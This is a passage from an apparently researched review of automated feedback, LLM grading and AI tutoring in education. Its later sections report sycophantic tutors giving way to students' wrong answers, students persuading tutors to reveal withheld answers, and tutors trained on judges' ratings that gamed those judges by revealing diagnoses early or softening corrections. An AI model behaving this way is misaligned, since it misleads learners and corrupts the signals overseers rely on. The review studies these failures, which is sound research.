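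*Enhancing Scientific Argumentation with Automated Feedback* (Liu, Pallant and colleagues, 2018) gives examples from the same line of work. When a student had made a claim without explaining it, the generic comment was a request for "scientific evidence and reasoning that support your claim". The contextualised comment was a request to explain "how energy packets interact with greenhouse gases in the model", and to use evidence of how the temperature changed when carbon dioxide was removed.

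Two experiments that randomly assigned classes had more mixed results. In one, by Liu, Pallant and colleagues, 168 students got generic comments and 230 got contextualised ones. Both groups improved their scores by about the same amount and spent about the same time on the tasks, but students with generic comments revised more, an average of 2.20 times compared with 1.77. Contextualised comments may therefore have helped students make the same progress with fewer revisions.

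Olivera-Aguilar, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing the Effect of Contextualized Versus Generic Automated Feedback*, compared 227 students in 11 classes with 138 students in 9 classes. Students who received contextualised comments had higher final scores, but the size of the difference varied with their first score, number of revisions and gender. With only 20 classes, a few unusually good or difficult ones could have affected the result. Contextualised comments probably help somewhat, but both experiments used scores from within the unit, so neither shows that students could write a better argument without the software.

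Log files are good evidence of who revised, how often, and how the software's score changed, but they can't show why a student revised or whether revising caused the student to learn. Zhu and colleagues found that students who revised more had larger score increases, but this is partly because a student who never revises an argument keeps the first score, so the increase has to be zero.

Liu, Pallant and colleagues followed 343 students through a unit on fresh water, with a separate test of scientific argument before and after. The average score rose from 18.8 to 26.0. Among students with similar starting scores and backgrounds, each extra revision was associated with a final score about a quarter of a point higher. Revising may have taught them something, but students chose whether to revise, and more diligent students probably revise more and learn more anyway. The study also had no comparison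 group, so the seven-point gain includes the effect of everything else in the unit.

Zhu and colleagues found that students with higher first scores were more likely to revise, unlike the high scorers in Moore and MacArthur's essay study. This may be because students with low scores don't always understand the comments well enough to act on them.

Students also have to believe that a comment is about their work. According to Tansomboon, Gerard and colleagues (2017), students often assume that automated guidance is generic even when the software has adapted it to their answer, and they don't always seriously try to use it. Adapted comments might help more if they mentioned something the student wrote.

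### Scores, praise and further attempts

Students can see from a score how far they have to go, but not how to get there. *Automated text scoring and real‐time adjustable feedback* describes HASbot, the software in the climate and water units, which returned a score with each comment. Liu, Pallant and colleagues observed that some students became irritated when they revised an argument and got the same score and comment again. When the software scored an argument too generously, students had less reason to improve it. Because students received scores and comments together, these studies can't show how they would have responded to the comments alone.

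A much older experiment suggests that hiding the score may help. In 1988, Ruth Butler gave 132 pupils in fifth and sixth grade some puzzle-like tasks over three sessions. Some pupils got written comments, some got grades, and some got both. By the last session, those who had received only comments showed more interest and did better than those who had received grades, with or without comments. The tasks weren't school subjects, though, and a grade from a teacher may matter more to a child than a number on a screen that changes with every attempt.

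Praise and rewards have weaker support than explanations. A 2007 review by Hattie and Timperley concluded that praise aimed at the student is the least effective kind of feedback. Wisniewski and colleagues, who set out to check that review, found that about a fifth of the effects on motivation were negative, and that 86% of the feedback behind those negative effects consisted of rewards or punishments with little information. A friendly tone may still be worthwhile. Students in the water unit seemed more willing to revise because the feedback came from what Liu, Pallant and colleagues call a "friendly, non-judgmental robot". But "Good try!" doesn't correct the belief that 3(x + 4) equals 3x + 4, and it could make the mistake seem less important.

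Whether another attempt is useful depends on the feedback that comes before it. If the tutor has displayed the answer, 3x + 12, a second attempt shows only that the student can copy. If the tutor has asked a question or explained the rule, a second attempt lets the student use that information. A new problem, such as 5(x + 2), is better still because the student can't solve it by copying the last answer. If the tutor has only marked the answer wrong, another attempt may be just a guess, although Hao and colleagues' programming students may have resubmitted so often because they had too little information to do anything else.

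### Does the wording reduce gaming?

None of these experiments on wording or timing measured gaming, so they can't show which messages discourage it. A message that helps students won't necessarily reduce gaming, just as the clearer problem text in the MATHia trial helped weaker readers without changing how much they gamed.

Baker and colleagues found a link between abstract hints and gaming, which is the closest evidence on wording, but the lessons they compared differed in many other ways. The animated dog and the progress displays came closer to testing feedback, though they changed more than the words.

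A direct test would be fairly simple to set up. A tutor could randomly give students who enter 3x + 4 either the correct answer, the explanation or the question, and keep each student on the same kind of message for several weeks. Researchers would compare how often each group gamed later steps and how well it did on a delayed, unaided test.

Gaming would be harder to measure. Most detectors rely partly on how quickly students act, so students who got long explanations could appear to game less than those who saw only "Incorrect," just because they had more to read. The researchers would need to have people label a sample of the logs from each group, then check that the detector worked equally well for all three messages.

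## What changes when a language model grades the work and writes the feedback?

A language model can grade answers worded in ways nobody foresaw and write feedback on what each student should fix. Students usually hand in better work while they have this feedback, but on later tests without it, they have mostly scored about the same as other students or only slightly higher. The model also makes mistakes, and its explanations are just as fluent when the grade is wrong.

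### How a model marks an answer

Suppose that students have to explain in one sentence what `largest` does, and that a language model marks their answers. The software usually works like this:

1. It puts together a prompt, a single text that contains the teacher's instructions, the question, a rubric (a list of what earns marks), a reference answer and the student's answer. Some teachers also include a few answers that people have already marked.
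2. The model processes the prompt as a sequence of short pieces of text and calculates how likely each possible next piece is.
3. It picks a piece, adds it to the sequence and repeats the calculation until it has written a verdict and a comment.
4. The software finds the mark in the model's text and shows it to the student with the comment.

In the invented example, the word-weight grader rejected "Returns the value in the list that no other value exceeds" because the usual words were missing. A language model has no list of words to look for, and its training text contains many ways of describing a largest number, so it can treat them as equivalent. It can also interpret a phrase like "not the smallest". If the rubric requires the number itself, the model can reject "the position of the largest number" even if no earlier student made that mistake.

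This flexibility doesn't guarantee better marking, since GPT-4 was only about as accurate as the word-weight grader on questions like this one.

A language model that grades without a reference answer can give full marks to a wrong answer. *Overview of the Sensemaking Task at the ELOQUENT 2025 Lab* (Šindelář and Bojar, 2025) describes a competition in which some language models answered questions about a text and others scored the answers from 0 to 100. The scoring models accepted garbled answers and answers to the wrong question. In one case the right answer was "TRUE, SECTION C", and Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, gave 100 to two answers of "FALSE". It had the source text but no reference answer, which a classroom grader would normally have. The answers also came from software, so the results don't show how often a student would benefit from such an error.

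### Too generous or too strict?

Language models don't all err in the same direction. AlGhamdi (2026), in *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System*, had Claude Opus 4.6 mark a computer graphics exam handwritten in a mixture of Arabic and English. On the 20 papers that AlGhamdi also marked, Claude's totals correlated with AlGhamdi's at 0.97 but were too high by an average of 0.68 marks out of 20.

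Claude's total marks were close to the lecturer's, although the comparison covers only a few papers marked by one lecturer. But one of its recurring mistakes was to give credit for keywords when the answer didn't show an understanding of the concept behind them. The average error in the total can therefore be small even when some individual questions receive undeserved credit, which a student practising with the grader would see.

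Other models have been stricter than people. In *Exploring the potential of ChatGPT for feedback and evaluation in experimental physics* (2026), ChatGPT gave 57 laboratory reports an average score of 7.91, while instructors gave them 8.63. The two also ranked the reports differently, with a correlation of only 0.38. AlGhamdi describes a 2025 study in which Wang and colleagues found that models from OpenAI and Anthropic generally gave lower scores than human raters on 4,315 essays.

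Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *When LLMs Help*, looked at why a model might be stricter. They had OpenAI's o3-mini and several teaching assistants grade 30 students' answers to a five-part proof question. The model and a graduate assistant chose the same rubric category for solution quality 67% of the time, while graduate and undergraduate assistants agreed 87% of the time. On the last part, which built on the earlier ones, those rates were 33% and 93%.

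The model had often found a real mistake but graded it more harshly than the assistants did. It also required steps that the course allowed students to skip, and it sometimes marked down a proof for taking a different approach from the instructor's. This last problem partly undoes the advantage of accepting paraphrases, because the model may recognise the reference answer in other words but still penalise a student who solved the problem another way.

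The rubric can matter as much as the model. In a 2024 study by Morjaria and colleagues, ChatGPT-4 scored medical students' short answers about 0.4 points too high on a five-point scale. The difference disappeared when the researchers gave the model a rubric written for the question.

Results from one course are a poor guide to the next because so much depends on the task and the rubric. *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026) cites a pilot with 191 students in which the model's scores had no significant correlation with human scores, and a study of several courses with structured rubrics in which the correlation was high. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026) rates several open models as equal to or better than a human grader on two computer-science exams.

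A school can also leave the doubtful cases to people. AlGhamdi describes a study by Kortemeyer and colleagues in which GPT-5 graded the written part of a calculus exam for 342 students. When the researchers kept only the marks that passed a strict confidence check, agreement with the teaching assistants (R²) rose from 0.85 to 0.95. But people then had to grade about 70% of the items, which would be impractical when students expect feedback within seconds.

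### The same answer, marked twice

Unlike a word-weight grader, a language model may give the same text different marks. A setting called temperature controls how often the model picks a less likely piece of text. AlGhamdi reports that Xue and colleagues (2026) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet score each answer five times. Agreement between the five scores (kappa, where 1 is perfect) was 0.985 at temperature 0 and 0.750 at temperature 1.

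At the higher setting, a student whose wrong answer fails could resubmit it unchanged and sometimes pass. This makes unlimited attempts riskier with such a grader.

Setting the temperature to 0 helps make marking consistent, but consistent marking can still be wrong. Xue and colleagues found that a model's agreement with itself was unrelated to its agreement with human graders. Claude Opus 4.6 was very consistent when it regraded 15 of AlGhamdi's papers a week later (a reliability of 0.96), but it was still slightly generous. Marks can also change with the prompt, the rubric and the order of the answers, according to *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (2026).

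There is less evidence that these graders reward length or fluency in students' answers. AlGhamdi cites a 2024 study by Grévisse in which GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro graded 2,288 answers by medical students, and the length of an answer was only weakly linked to its grade. Even a strong link would be hard to interpret, because knowledgeable students often have more to write. In Walsh and Ivan's experiment, pasting in a second copy of an answer lowered the score from a GPT-5 scorer, which also counts against a simple preference for length.

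### Confident errors in the feedback

Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch (2025), in *Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?*, checked every message that GPT-4 wrote to 70 students who took a mock statistics exam in Munich. The software gave the model the correct answers and the marking guidelines. Even so, 167 of the 2,389 messages (7%) contained an error, an average of about 2.4 such messages per student.

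The students who most needed help got more of the faulty messages. About 11% of the messages about wrong answers contained an error, compared with under 3% of those about right answers.

Some errors were easy to spot. Ten students wrote correctly that people spend 0.3021 euros more on holidays for each extra euro of income, and the model told them the right answer was 30 cents. Others would have been hard for a beginner to notice. One question introduced a new table, but in 34 messages the model used figures from an earlier table. In 30 others, it treated a variable that recorded only whether a household had children as the number of children.

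Feedback can also be accurate but inconsistent. Among students who chose the same correct options on a multiple-choice question, some got one line of confirmation, while others also got an explanation of why the remaining option was wrong.

The study measured the quality of the messages and the students' opinions, but not learning. Of the students who answered the survey, 93% called the feedback useful. But students who don't notice an error have no reason to lower their rating, so a high rating is weak evidence that the feedback is accurate.

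Human feedback has faults too. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (Chen, Haldar and colleagues, 2026) compared feedback from OpenAI's o1 with feedback from nine teaching assistants on 90 explanations of code. Researchers rated each message on criteria such as whether it identified a flaw and suggested a next step without giving away the answer. One teaching assistant often wrote the best message, but the model's average rating was higher than the assistants'.

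A second model can check the feedback before students see it, but its judgments also need checking. Qian, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeanLLM*, found that models given only a prompt agreed poorly with experts about the quality of feedback. After extra training on experts' scores, GPT-4.1 matched the experts 79.8% of the time. The researchers tested it on synthetic assignments, so it may do worse on real ones.

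### Better drafts

*A Survey on Feedback Types in Automated Programming Assessment Systems* (2025) compared a language model's hints with more familiar feedback in a study of 212 programming students at two Austrian universities. Each student solved three exercises on arrays, with a different kind of feedback for each: compiler messages, which report little more than code that won't run; unit test results, which most programming autograders provide; or hints from GPT-3.5-Turbo. The model received the exercise and the student's code, with instructions not to give the full solution. Students could submit as often as they liked.

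| Feedback | Average score (out of 100) | Median score | Average submissions | Students' rating (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler messages | 41 | 24 | 8.0 | 3.4 |
| Unit tests | 58 | 70 | 8.1 | 4.8 |
| Model's hints | 65 | 86 | 9.0 | 4.2 |

The scores came from an extra set of tests by independent instructors, so students couldn't raise them just by writing what the model marks highly. This makes the result more convincing than one based on the model's own marks. But students wrote the scored draft with the feedback in front of them, and they took no later test without it.

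The exercises may also explain part of the difference, because the study paired each one with a single kind of feedback. Teachers at both universities had tried to make the three exercises equally hard, but a slightly easier exercise could account for a gap as small as seven points. The 24-point gap between hints and compiler messages is harder to explain this way.

Students waited an average of 113 seconds between submissions when they had the model's hints, compared with 95 seconds when they had unit tests. The researchers interpret this as deeper engagement, though a paragraph of advice also takes longer to read than a list of failed tests. Students preferred the unit tests. Some complained that the model reported errors that didn't exist, or kept suggesting changes once the code was mostly correct.

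In *Autograding Mathematical Induction Proofs with Natural Language Processing*, Zhao, Silva and Poulsen (2024) also found that students wrote better drafts. The students were writing proofs by induction, which show that a statement holds for the first number and that whenever it holds for one number, it holds for the next. The grader used GPT-3 only to turn each proof into a string of numbers. A simpler statistical model then scored each proof on seven rubric points, and students saw messages the researchers had written in advance.

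The researchers randomly assigned 169 students who hadn't yet studied induction in the course either to get this feedback or to check their own proofs against the rubric. After adjusting for first-draft scores, they found that students who got the feedback scored 11 to 12 points higher on their best drafts, on a 100-point scale.

Some of that gain may not reflect better mathematics. The scores appear to come from the autograder itself, which was wrong on about one rubric judgement in nine. A student who can see the score can keep whatever change raised it, including one the grader credited by mistake. The students checking their own work couldn't do this. Zhao and colleagues plan to use a delayed test without the autograder, which would show how much of the improvement lasts.

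### Tests without the feedback

Thomas, Borchers and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Generated Feedback Supports Learning If Learners Choose to Use It*, studied 885 college students who were training to tutor children, and gave them a test without feedback. In each short lesson, the trainees wrote what they would say in a given situation, and some could ask GPT-3.5-turbo for an explanation and a better version. One trainee, for example, wrote "Aaron, I see you made a mistake in the first step." The model's suggested version invited Aaron to take a closer look at the step together, without mentioning the mistake.

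Trainees who used the feedback scored 0.10 standard deviations higher on the later test than those who didn't. But they had chosen to use it, and may have been more diligent to begin with. Offering the feedback had no significant effect (an estimate of −0.08). Trainees used it in only about a third of the lessons where it was available, which would dilute any benefit.

In the lesson on reacting to errors, trainees who used the feedback averaged 64% on the test, those who had the option but didn't use it averaged 56%, and those who never had the option averaged 73%. Comparing only the first two groups would make the feedback look helpful, even though trainees without access scored highest. The groups may also have differed in other ways, because for some lessons everyone had the option for a period.

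Thomas and colleagues then adjusted for how likely each trainee was to ask for feedback. They found a significant benefit in two of the seven lessons, of 0.28 and 0.33 standard deviations, which is only modest evidence given the number of lessons tested. Opinions were much more positive than the test scores, and the feedback was rated helpful 94% of the time.

The trainees took the test unaided, but a language model, GPT-4o, scored their written answers. Those who had used the feedback wrote about six more words on one answer. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that some may have copied or adapted the model's earlier suggestions. Human markers could check whether the longer answers were better.

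Chen and colleagues summarise four randomised trials, by Meyer, Zhou, Kinder and their respective colleagues and by Pankiewicz and Baker, that also looked at later work:

| Trial | Learners and model | With the feedback | Later work without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meyer and colleagues | 459 tenth-graders writing essays in English; GPT-3.5-turbo | Revised essays 0.19 standard deviations better | New essay 0.13 better, not significant |
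| Zhou and colleagues | 257 beginning programmers; GPT-4 | Slightly higher scores, fewer students stuck | Almost all benefits gone |
| Pankiewicz and Baker | 248 beginning programmers; GPT-4o | Less confusion and frustration reported | Scores no different, but work finished in 27 minutes instead of 33 |
| Kinder and colleagues | 269 trainee teachers; GPT-4 | Rated more useful than fixed expert feedback | Decisions no more accurate, but better justified |

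The trial by Zhou and colleagues is the clearest warning, because the same students had the feedback for the first half of each module and lost it for the second. The essay trial is less clear, because its estimated effect on the new essay was only a little smaller than on the revised one. The benefit may have carried over but been too small to detect.

Kinder and colleagues set the hardest comparison, since their control group got an expert's explanation instead of nothing. The improvement in justifications is therefore a small but good sign. Faster work is also useful, even if the scores don't change.

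Most of these trials used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Newer models should give more accurate feedback, but accuracy alone may not solve the problem that Zhou and colleagues found. A perfectly accurate hint or chatbot answer can still save students the work of finding an error themselves.

### Do students write for the model?

Some students adjust their work to what they think the model will mark highly, but it isn't clear how many. In the proof study, students experimented on the grader and noticed that changes with no mathematical meaning affected their marks. One reported that "Spacing my sentences out into separate paragraphs improved my grade by 15%". Another gained marks at first by swapping one multiplication symbol for another, but changing the rest made no difference.

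Telling students that a model judges meaning may not stop them from hunting for particular words. When Orgill and colleagues asked for bad experiences with their GPT-4 grader, 14 of the 53 students who had been told this complained that it was too strict, as did 13 of the 44 who had not. One student who had not been told wrote, "I was getting marked off for missing one word in my answer". Students who believe this have a reason to hunt for the missing word, even if they are wrong about the grader. Orgill and colleagues suggest that students may come to treat an AI grader as an adversary, but they didn't test the idea.

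The strictness that Mahinpei and colleagues found could have a similar effect. If a model marks down unusual proofs, students who want high marks have an incentive to imitate the instructor's solution, even when they have a good idea of their own. Students can also manipulate such graders through the text they submit.

Students can now satisfy a grader without working out what it rewards, by asking another language model to write or polish the answer. Karjus, Leoste and Õun (2026), in *Student Evaluation of Repeated AI Feedback Across a Semester of Writing*, studied a course where this would have been easy. Over a semester, 283 Estonian students wrote short reflective essays, got feedback from an AI tool of their choice and judged how helpful it was. Across 2,988 essays, students judged the feedback unhelpful about a tenth of the time, and did so more often towards the end of the semester.

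The researchers also had to use software to estimate how many of the essays students had probably written without help. If a model wrote both the essay and the feedback, neither would show what the student could do. The study examined feedback and opinions, not marks, so it doesn't show that students used AI to satisfy an AI grader. Thomas and colleagues raise that possibility more directly, noting that some of their trainees may have had a model write the test answers that GPT-4o then marked. They think this was rare because little depended on the score.

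The tactic might work especially well if models favour writing like their own. Chen and colleagues found that o1 rated its own feedback more highly than human experts did. They tested feedback rather than student answers, so a grader might not show the same preference. To find out, researchers could have a model polish half of a set of student answers without changing the content, then compare the grader's marks with those of people who don't know which answers were polished.

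## How should an AI tutor respond when a student wants only the answer?

An AI tutor should usually ask the student to try a step first, and give more help if that doesn't work. In a large experiment at a Turkish high school, students who could ask a chatbot for answers during practice did worse when they had to work alone. Whether a tutor should keep refusing is less clear, because some students learn from a full solution and most can get one from another chatbot.

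### The same request, handled two ways

Suppose a student has to solve 3(x + 4) = 27 for homework and types, "What is the answer?" The tutor asks what the first step might be. "Idk, just tell me," the student writes, and the tutor suggests multiplying out the brackets. The student replies, "Please, I have ten more of these." The tutor says that ten is a lot, then writes out 3x + 12 = 27, 3x = 15 and x = 5. The student copies the 5 and pastes in the next problem.

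A second tutor gets the same first message and asks, "What does the 3 multiply?" The student writes, "The x." The tutor asks for the values of 3(x + 4) and 3x + 4 when x is 1. The student works out 15 and 7 and writes, "Oh, the 4 as well. So 3x + 12." The tutor confirms this and asks for the next step. The conversation takes a minute or two longer, but it uncovers a misconception that the first tutor had no chance to correct. It also depends on the student being willing to answer the first question, and another student might have closed the window instead.

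Asking a chatbot for the answer resembles hint abuse in older tutors, but those tutors had a fixed sequence of hints that anyone could click through, while a chatbot's reply depends partly on what the student writes. A student can reword a refused request or argue against the refusal, and because a model's replies vary, even repeating the same words may work. Zhao, Knežević and Käser (2026), in *Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks*, found that persuasion led many small open models to reveal answers they were instructed to withhold. GPT-5 resisted much better but sometimes gave hints that left little to work out.

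Answer-seeking seems to be common outside experiments too. According to FutureEd, an education think tank, Anthropic has reported that many college students appear to use AI to get answers.

### When the tutor agrees with a wrong answer

A student can also press a tutor to accept a mistake. Language models tend to agree with users who are wrong, a behavior known as sycophancy. *Check My Work?* (2025) measured how much a student's suggestion changes a model's answer. GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, was up to 15% more accurate when the student mentioned the right answer, and correspondingly less accurate when the student mentioned a wrong one. The larger GPT-4.1 switched to the student's answer on 6% of questions.

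Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, tested what happens when a student pushes back after a correction. Their scripted students held misconceptions from six subjects. After the tutor's first reply, the students cited notes or a teacher, appealed to feelings by asking not to be told they were wrong, or defended the mistake with advanced jargon that didn't apply. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each gave way in about 14% of their replies. GPT-5.2 gave way more often to appeals to feelings (18%) than to jargon (8%). For Claude, the rates were 9% and 18%.

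The same two models marked the replies first, and they often missed cases where a tutor gave way politely. GPT-5.2 flagged none of its own 322 failures. The researchers themselves settled every disagreement between the models. They also rechecked 98 replies on which the models had agreed, and found another 10 failures. If that rate held for all the replies on which the models agreed, the tutors gave way in over 20% of their replies. But the two people who made the final judgements were arguing that sycophancy is a safety risk, and both companies have since released newer models.

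For the student, a reply like this is a false positive with an explanation. Friendly agreement seems no more likely than the Illinois grader's ticks to make students look for a mistake. Kasneci and Kasneci didn't measure learning, so the size of the harm is unknown.

### The experiment in Turkish classrooms

The clearest evidence that answer-seeking harms learning comes from high-school mathematics. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, PNAS, 2025) compared a plain chatbot, an AI tutor with guardrails and no AI. An earlier version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024), describes the experiment in detail.

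Nearly 1,000 students in grades 9 to 11 took part in the autumn of 2023, and the main analysis covered 839 of them. Each class had four 90-minute sessions, in which the teacher reviewed a topic and the students practised and then took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems.

The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to one of three kinds of help during practice. One group had only the textbook and course notes. A second could also use a chat window running GPT-4, much like ordinary ChatGPT. The third had the same window, but the researchers had given the model the solution to each problem, a list of common mistakes, and instructions to offer hints without giving away the answer.

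| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28% | 32% |
| Books, notes and plain chatbot | 42% | 27% |
| Books, notes and guarded tutor | 65% | 32% |

The abstract reports these differences as percentages of the scores without AI. The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the guarded tutor by 127%, but students who had used the plain chatbot then scored 17% lower on the exam. That loss is about 5 points out of 100, with a plausible range of roughly 1 to 10. The guarded tutor's effect on the exam was close to zero, so the safeguards seem to have prevented harm without adding learning.

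When the researchers sent the plain chatbot the students' most common message, "What is the answer?", it gave the right answer only 51% of the time. The evidence points more towards students copying its answers than towards its mistakes misleading them. Errors in the chatbot's reasoning lowered practice scores, but there was no clear sign that they lowered scores on the matching exam problems. Errors in simple arithmetic lowered practice scores about as much as errors in reasoning, although students should have found the arithmetic easier to check.

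Students with the plain chatbot didn't realize they had learned less, and those with the guarded tutor thought they had done better on the exam, although they hadn't.

The experiment can't show that withholding answers protected the third group. Their tutor also had the correct solutions and the teachers' advice on common mistakes, so it gave better help as well as fewer answers. Practice scores also counted towards final grades, which gave students a reason to copy that they might not have had in ungraded practice.

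GPT-4 is also now old, and current models would get far more of these problems right. Better models would remove much of the harm if wrong answers caused it, but if copying caused it, a chatbot that is nearly always right may tempt students to copy even more. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found no significant difference in learning between studies that used ChatGPT-3.5 and those that used ChatGPT-4, though both versions are too old to settle the question.

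### Later trials point both ways

Some newer results fit the Turkish pattern. *Generative AI alone may not be enough* (2025) describes a university course on mathematical proof in which one group got an AI tutor before the other. While only the first group had the tutor, it averaged 99.6% on homework and the other group averaged 96.6%, but their midterm scores didn't differ significantly. Both homework averages were close to the maximum, so the tutor had little room to show a benefit there. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) also reports that people who had AI help gave up more easily and did worse on their own.

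The largest trial with a positive result is *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026). It randomly assigned 2,383 adults, mostly students aged 18 to 23, to spend an hour with one of 13 AI tutors, with a human tutor on a video call, or watching unrelated videos. They took a practice section of the GRE before and after that hour. On the second test, which they took unaided, those with an AI tutor gained 6.2 percentage points more than those who watched the videos, or between one and two extra right answers out of 27. AI and human tutoring produced about the same gains overall, although the result for the verbal section alone was too uncertain to show this.

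These students had much less reason to ask for bare answers. They had volunteered for a paid study, had no homework to hand in, and knew a test was coming. The comparison was also easier to beat than the one in Turkey, where students without AI spent the same time practising with their books. Northcutt and colleagues, whose company Handshake AI funded the work, acknowledge that they didn't compare tutoring with solo practice. They also tested students immediately, so the gains may not have lasted.

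In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates learn about an unfamiliar topic and write an essay on it, with or without AI. Those with AI scored 0.25 standard deviations higher on tests of what they had learned, and the advantage was still there when they were tested again a week later. Contractor and Reyes report that the students used off-the-shelf AI under supervision and took both tests unaided. This is a counterexample to the idea that a chatbot without safeguards harms learning.

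The two results may be compatible. In the essay experiment, students with AI spent less time writing and more time looking for information, and the test covered that information. In Turkey, the chatbot did the same algebra that the exam later required. If this explanation is right, the danger is greatest when the tutor takes over the skill the student is supposed to practise. The studies also differed in subject, students' ages and AI models, so this explanation is only plausible.

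Two school trials are encouraging as well. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, by Google's LearnLM team and the mathematics platform Eedi (2025), describes a trial with 165 pupils at five British secondary schools. The pupils chatted either with human tutors alone or with LearnLM, a model Google had trained for teaching, under a human tutor's supervision. Pupils who got help from LearnLM solved 66.2% of new problems on later topics, compared with 60.7% for those who had only human tutors. *GPT-4 as a Homework Tutor Can Improve Student Engagement and Learning Outcomes*, by Vanzo, Pal Chowdhury and Sachan (2025), describes a trial in which high-school students of English did unsupervised interactive homework with feedback and follow-up questions. In both trials, the developers had designed the AI to teach. Microsoft's review *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom*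 (2025) stresses the same condition and warns that general-purpose chatbots without such a design can weaken critical thinking.

### Instructions, study modes and published guidelines

The easiest way to change a tutor's behaviour is to give the model instructions before the student's first message. In the Turkish experiment, the guarded tutor had instructions to ask what the student had done so far, to start by giving as little information as possible, and never to give the full solution. Teachers added notes on each problem. For a question about a line parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0, they warned that students might take the slope to be 2.

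The plain chatbot also had instructions to tutor the student, but they included "Please follow the student's instructions carefully", which gave it little reason to withhold the answer when a student asked "What is the answer?"

Students could still guess with the guarded version, because the model would confirm whether a proposed answer was right. The researchers partly fixed this by having the model ask students who produced an answer without guidance to explain how they got it. Zhao and colleagues found that tutors gave away far fewer answers when they had to plan each reply before writing it, or when a second model checked the reply first.

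Chatbot companies offer similar behaviour as a setting. In 2025, OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT, Google added Guided Learning to Gemini and Anthropic added a learning mode to Claude. These modes rely more on questions and hints than an ordinary chat does. But when OpenAI launched study mode, students could turn it off at any time, so it was better suited to students who already wanted to learn than to those who just wanted to finish.

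The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec (2024), which describes how the company's models should behave, includes an example in which a business has set up the model as a mathematics tutor and the student tells it to ignore its instructions and solve the problem. The recommended reply is a hint. Anthropic's guidelines for Claude put more weight on what the person would want on reflection. Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn programming, but someone who has said they want to improve should get a different kind of help. The hard case is a homework question in an ordinary chat, where nobody has set the model up as a tutor and the student hasn't mentioned wanting to learn.

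### Training a tutor with rewards

Developers can also use reinforcement learning to train the model itself to teach. The model holds practice conversations, software scores each one, and training makes the kinds of reply that scored well more likely. Because this takes thousands of conversations, another language model usually plays the student.

Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, built the score from two parts. After each conversation, the simulated student attempted the problem several times. Other models judged whether the tutor had given away the solution and whether its help was suitable:

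reward = share of attempts the student got right − penalty, if any judge objected

Suppose that giving the answer raises the student's success rate to 100%, while good hints raise it to 70%. With a penalty of 0.2 for giving the answer, the tutor's reward is 0.8 for the answer and 0.7 for hints, so it learns to give answers. Raising the penalty to 0.5 lowers the reward for the answer to 0.5, so the tutor learns to give hints.

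The results fit this logic fairly closely. The last column shows teaching quality as rated by a separate model not used in training, where higher numbers are better.

| Tutor | Rise in student's success (points) | Conversations that gave away the solution | Teaching rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 36.2 | 89.5% | −2.8 |
| Penalty of 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% | 2.7 |
| Penalty of 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% | 3.9 |
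| Penalty of 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% | 4.4 |
| Google's LearnLM 2.0 Flash | 4.3 | 0.9% | 6.8 |

In this table, the tutors with the best teaching ratings helped the simulated student least, as measured by the system's internal success rate. This doesn't prove they taught badly, because the student attempted the same problem with the whole conversation still available and could copy any answer the tutor had given.

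Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, replaced it with something closer to an unaided test. Their simulated student got a new problem of the same type and could see only its own side of the conversation, with the tutor's messages hidden. They measured the gain as a share of the possible improvement:

gain = (success after − success before) / (1 − success before)

A student who goes from 40% to 55%, for instance, has a gain of 0.15 / 0.60 = 0.25. (When success falls, the reward is simply the size of the drop.)

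This test alone gave a small tutor no incentive to withhold answers, because giving them away neither raised nor lowered its reward. Without a separate penalty, the tutor gave away the solution in 61% of conversations, compared with 31% with the penalty. The simulated student's gain was nearly the same in both cases (0.23 and 0.25).

The reward also changed behaviour that it didn't explicitly cover. In the largest model that Macina and colleagues trained, requests for students to justify their reasoning rose from 9% to 22% of the tutor's moves, but the model stopped asking students to work independently. The benefits of independent work appear over many problems, and each training conversation covered only one. A tutor trained this way might guide students well through a problem but never let them try one alone.

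### Can a tutor learn to look like a good teacher?

A tutor that trains on a judge's ratings learns what the judge rewards, which may not be the same as good teaching. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the general problem with a simple sum:

judge's score = true quality + the judge's biases + random error

When a tutor is trained on a judge's ratings, its score can rise because its tutoring improves or because it exploits the judge's biases. In the second case, the tutor is catering to its grader, as a student might. *PEARL* (2026), for example, trains a tutor on a judge's ratings of its accuracy, how well it avoids giving away answers, its use of guiding questions and its emotional support. If the judge rates any question as good guidance, the tutor can raise its score by asking questions that don't help the student.

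*ClinTutor-R1* (2025) provides some direct evidence that AI tutors can learn shortcuts. It describes a tutor for groups of medical students. When the reward emphasised whether the group reached the right diagnosis, the tutor learned to reveal it too early. Emphasising friendliness sometimes led the tutor to soften or avoid a correction, even when a student had drawn a dangerous conclusion. The developers responded by combining several criteria with a strict safety check.

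In a more telling test, Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues removed the simulated student's success from the reward, so that only the judges' approval counted. The student's success then rose by just 7.6 points, compared with 12.6 and 20.5 for two similar tutors trained on both success and approval. Yet the separate rating model scored this tutor's teaching only slightly lower, at 3.9 against 4.2 and 4.3.

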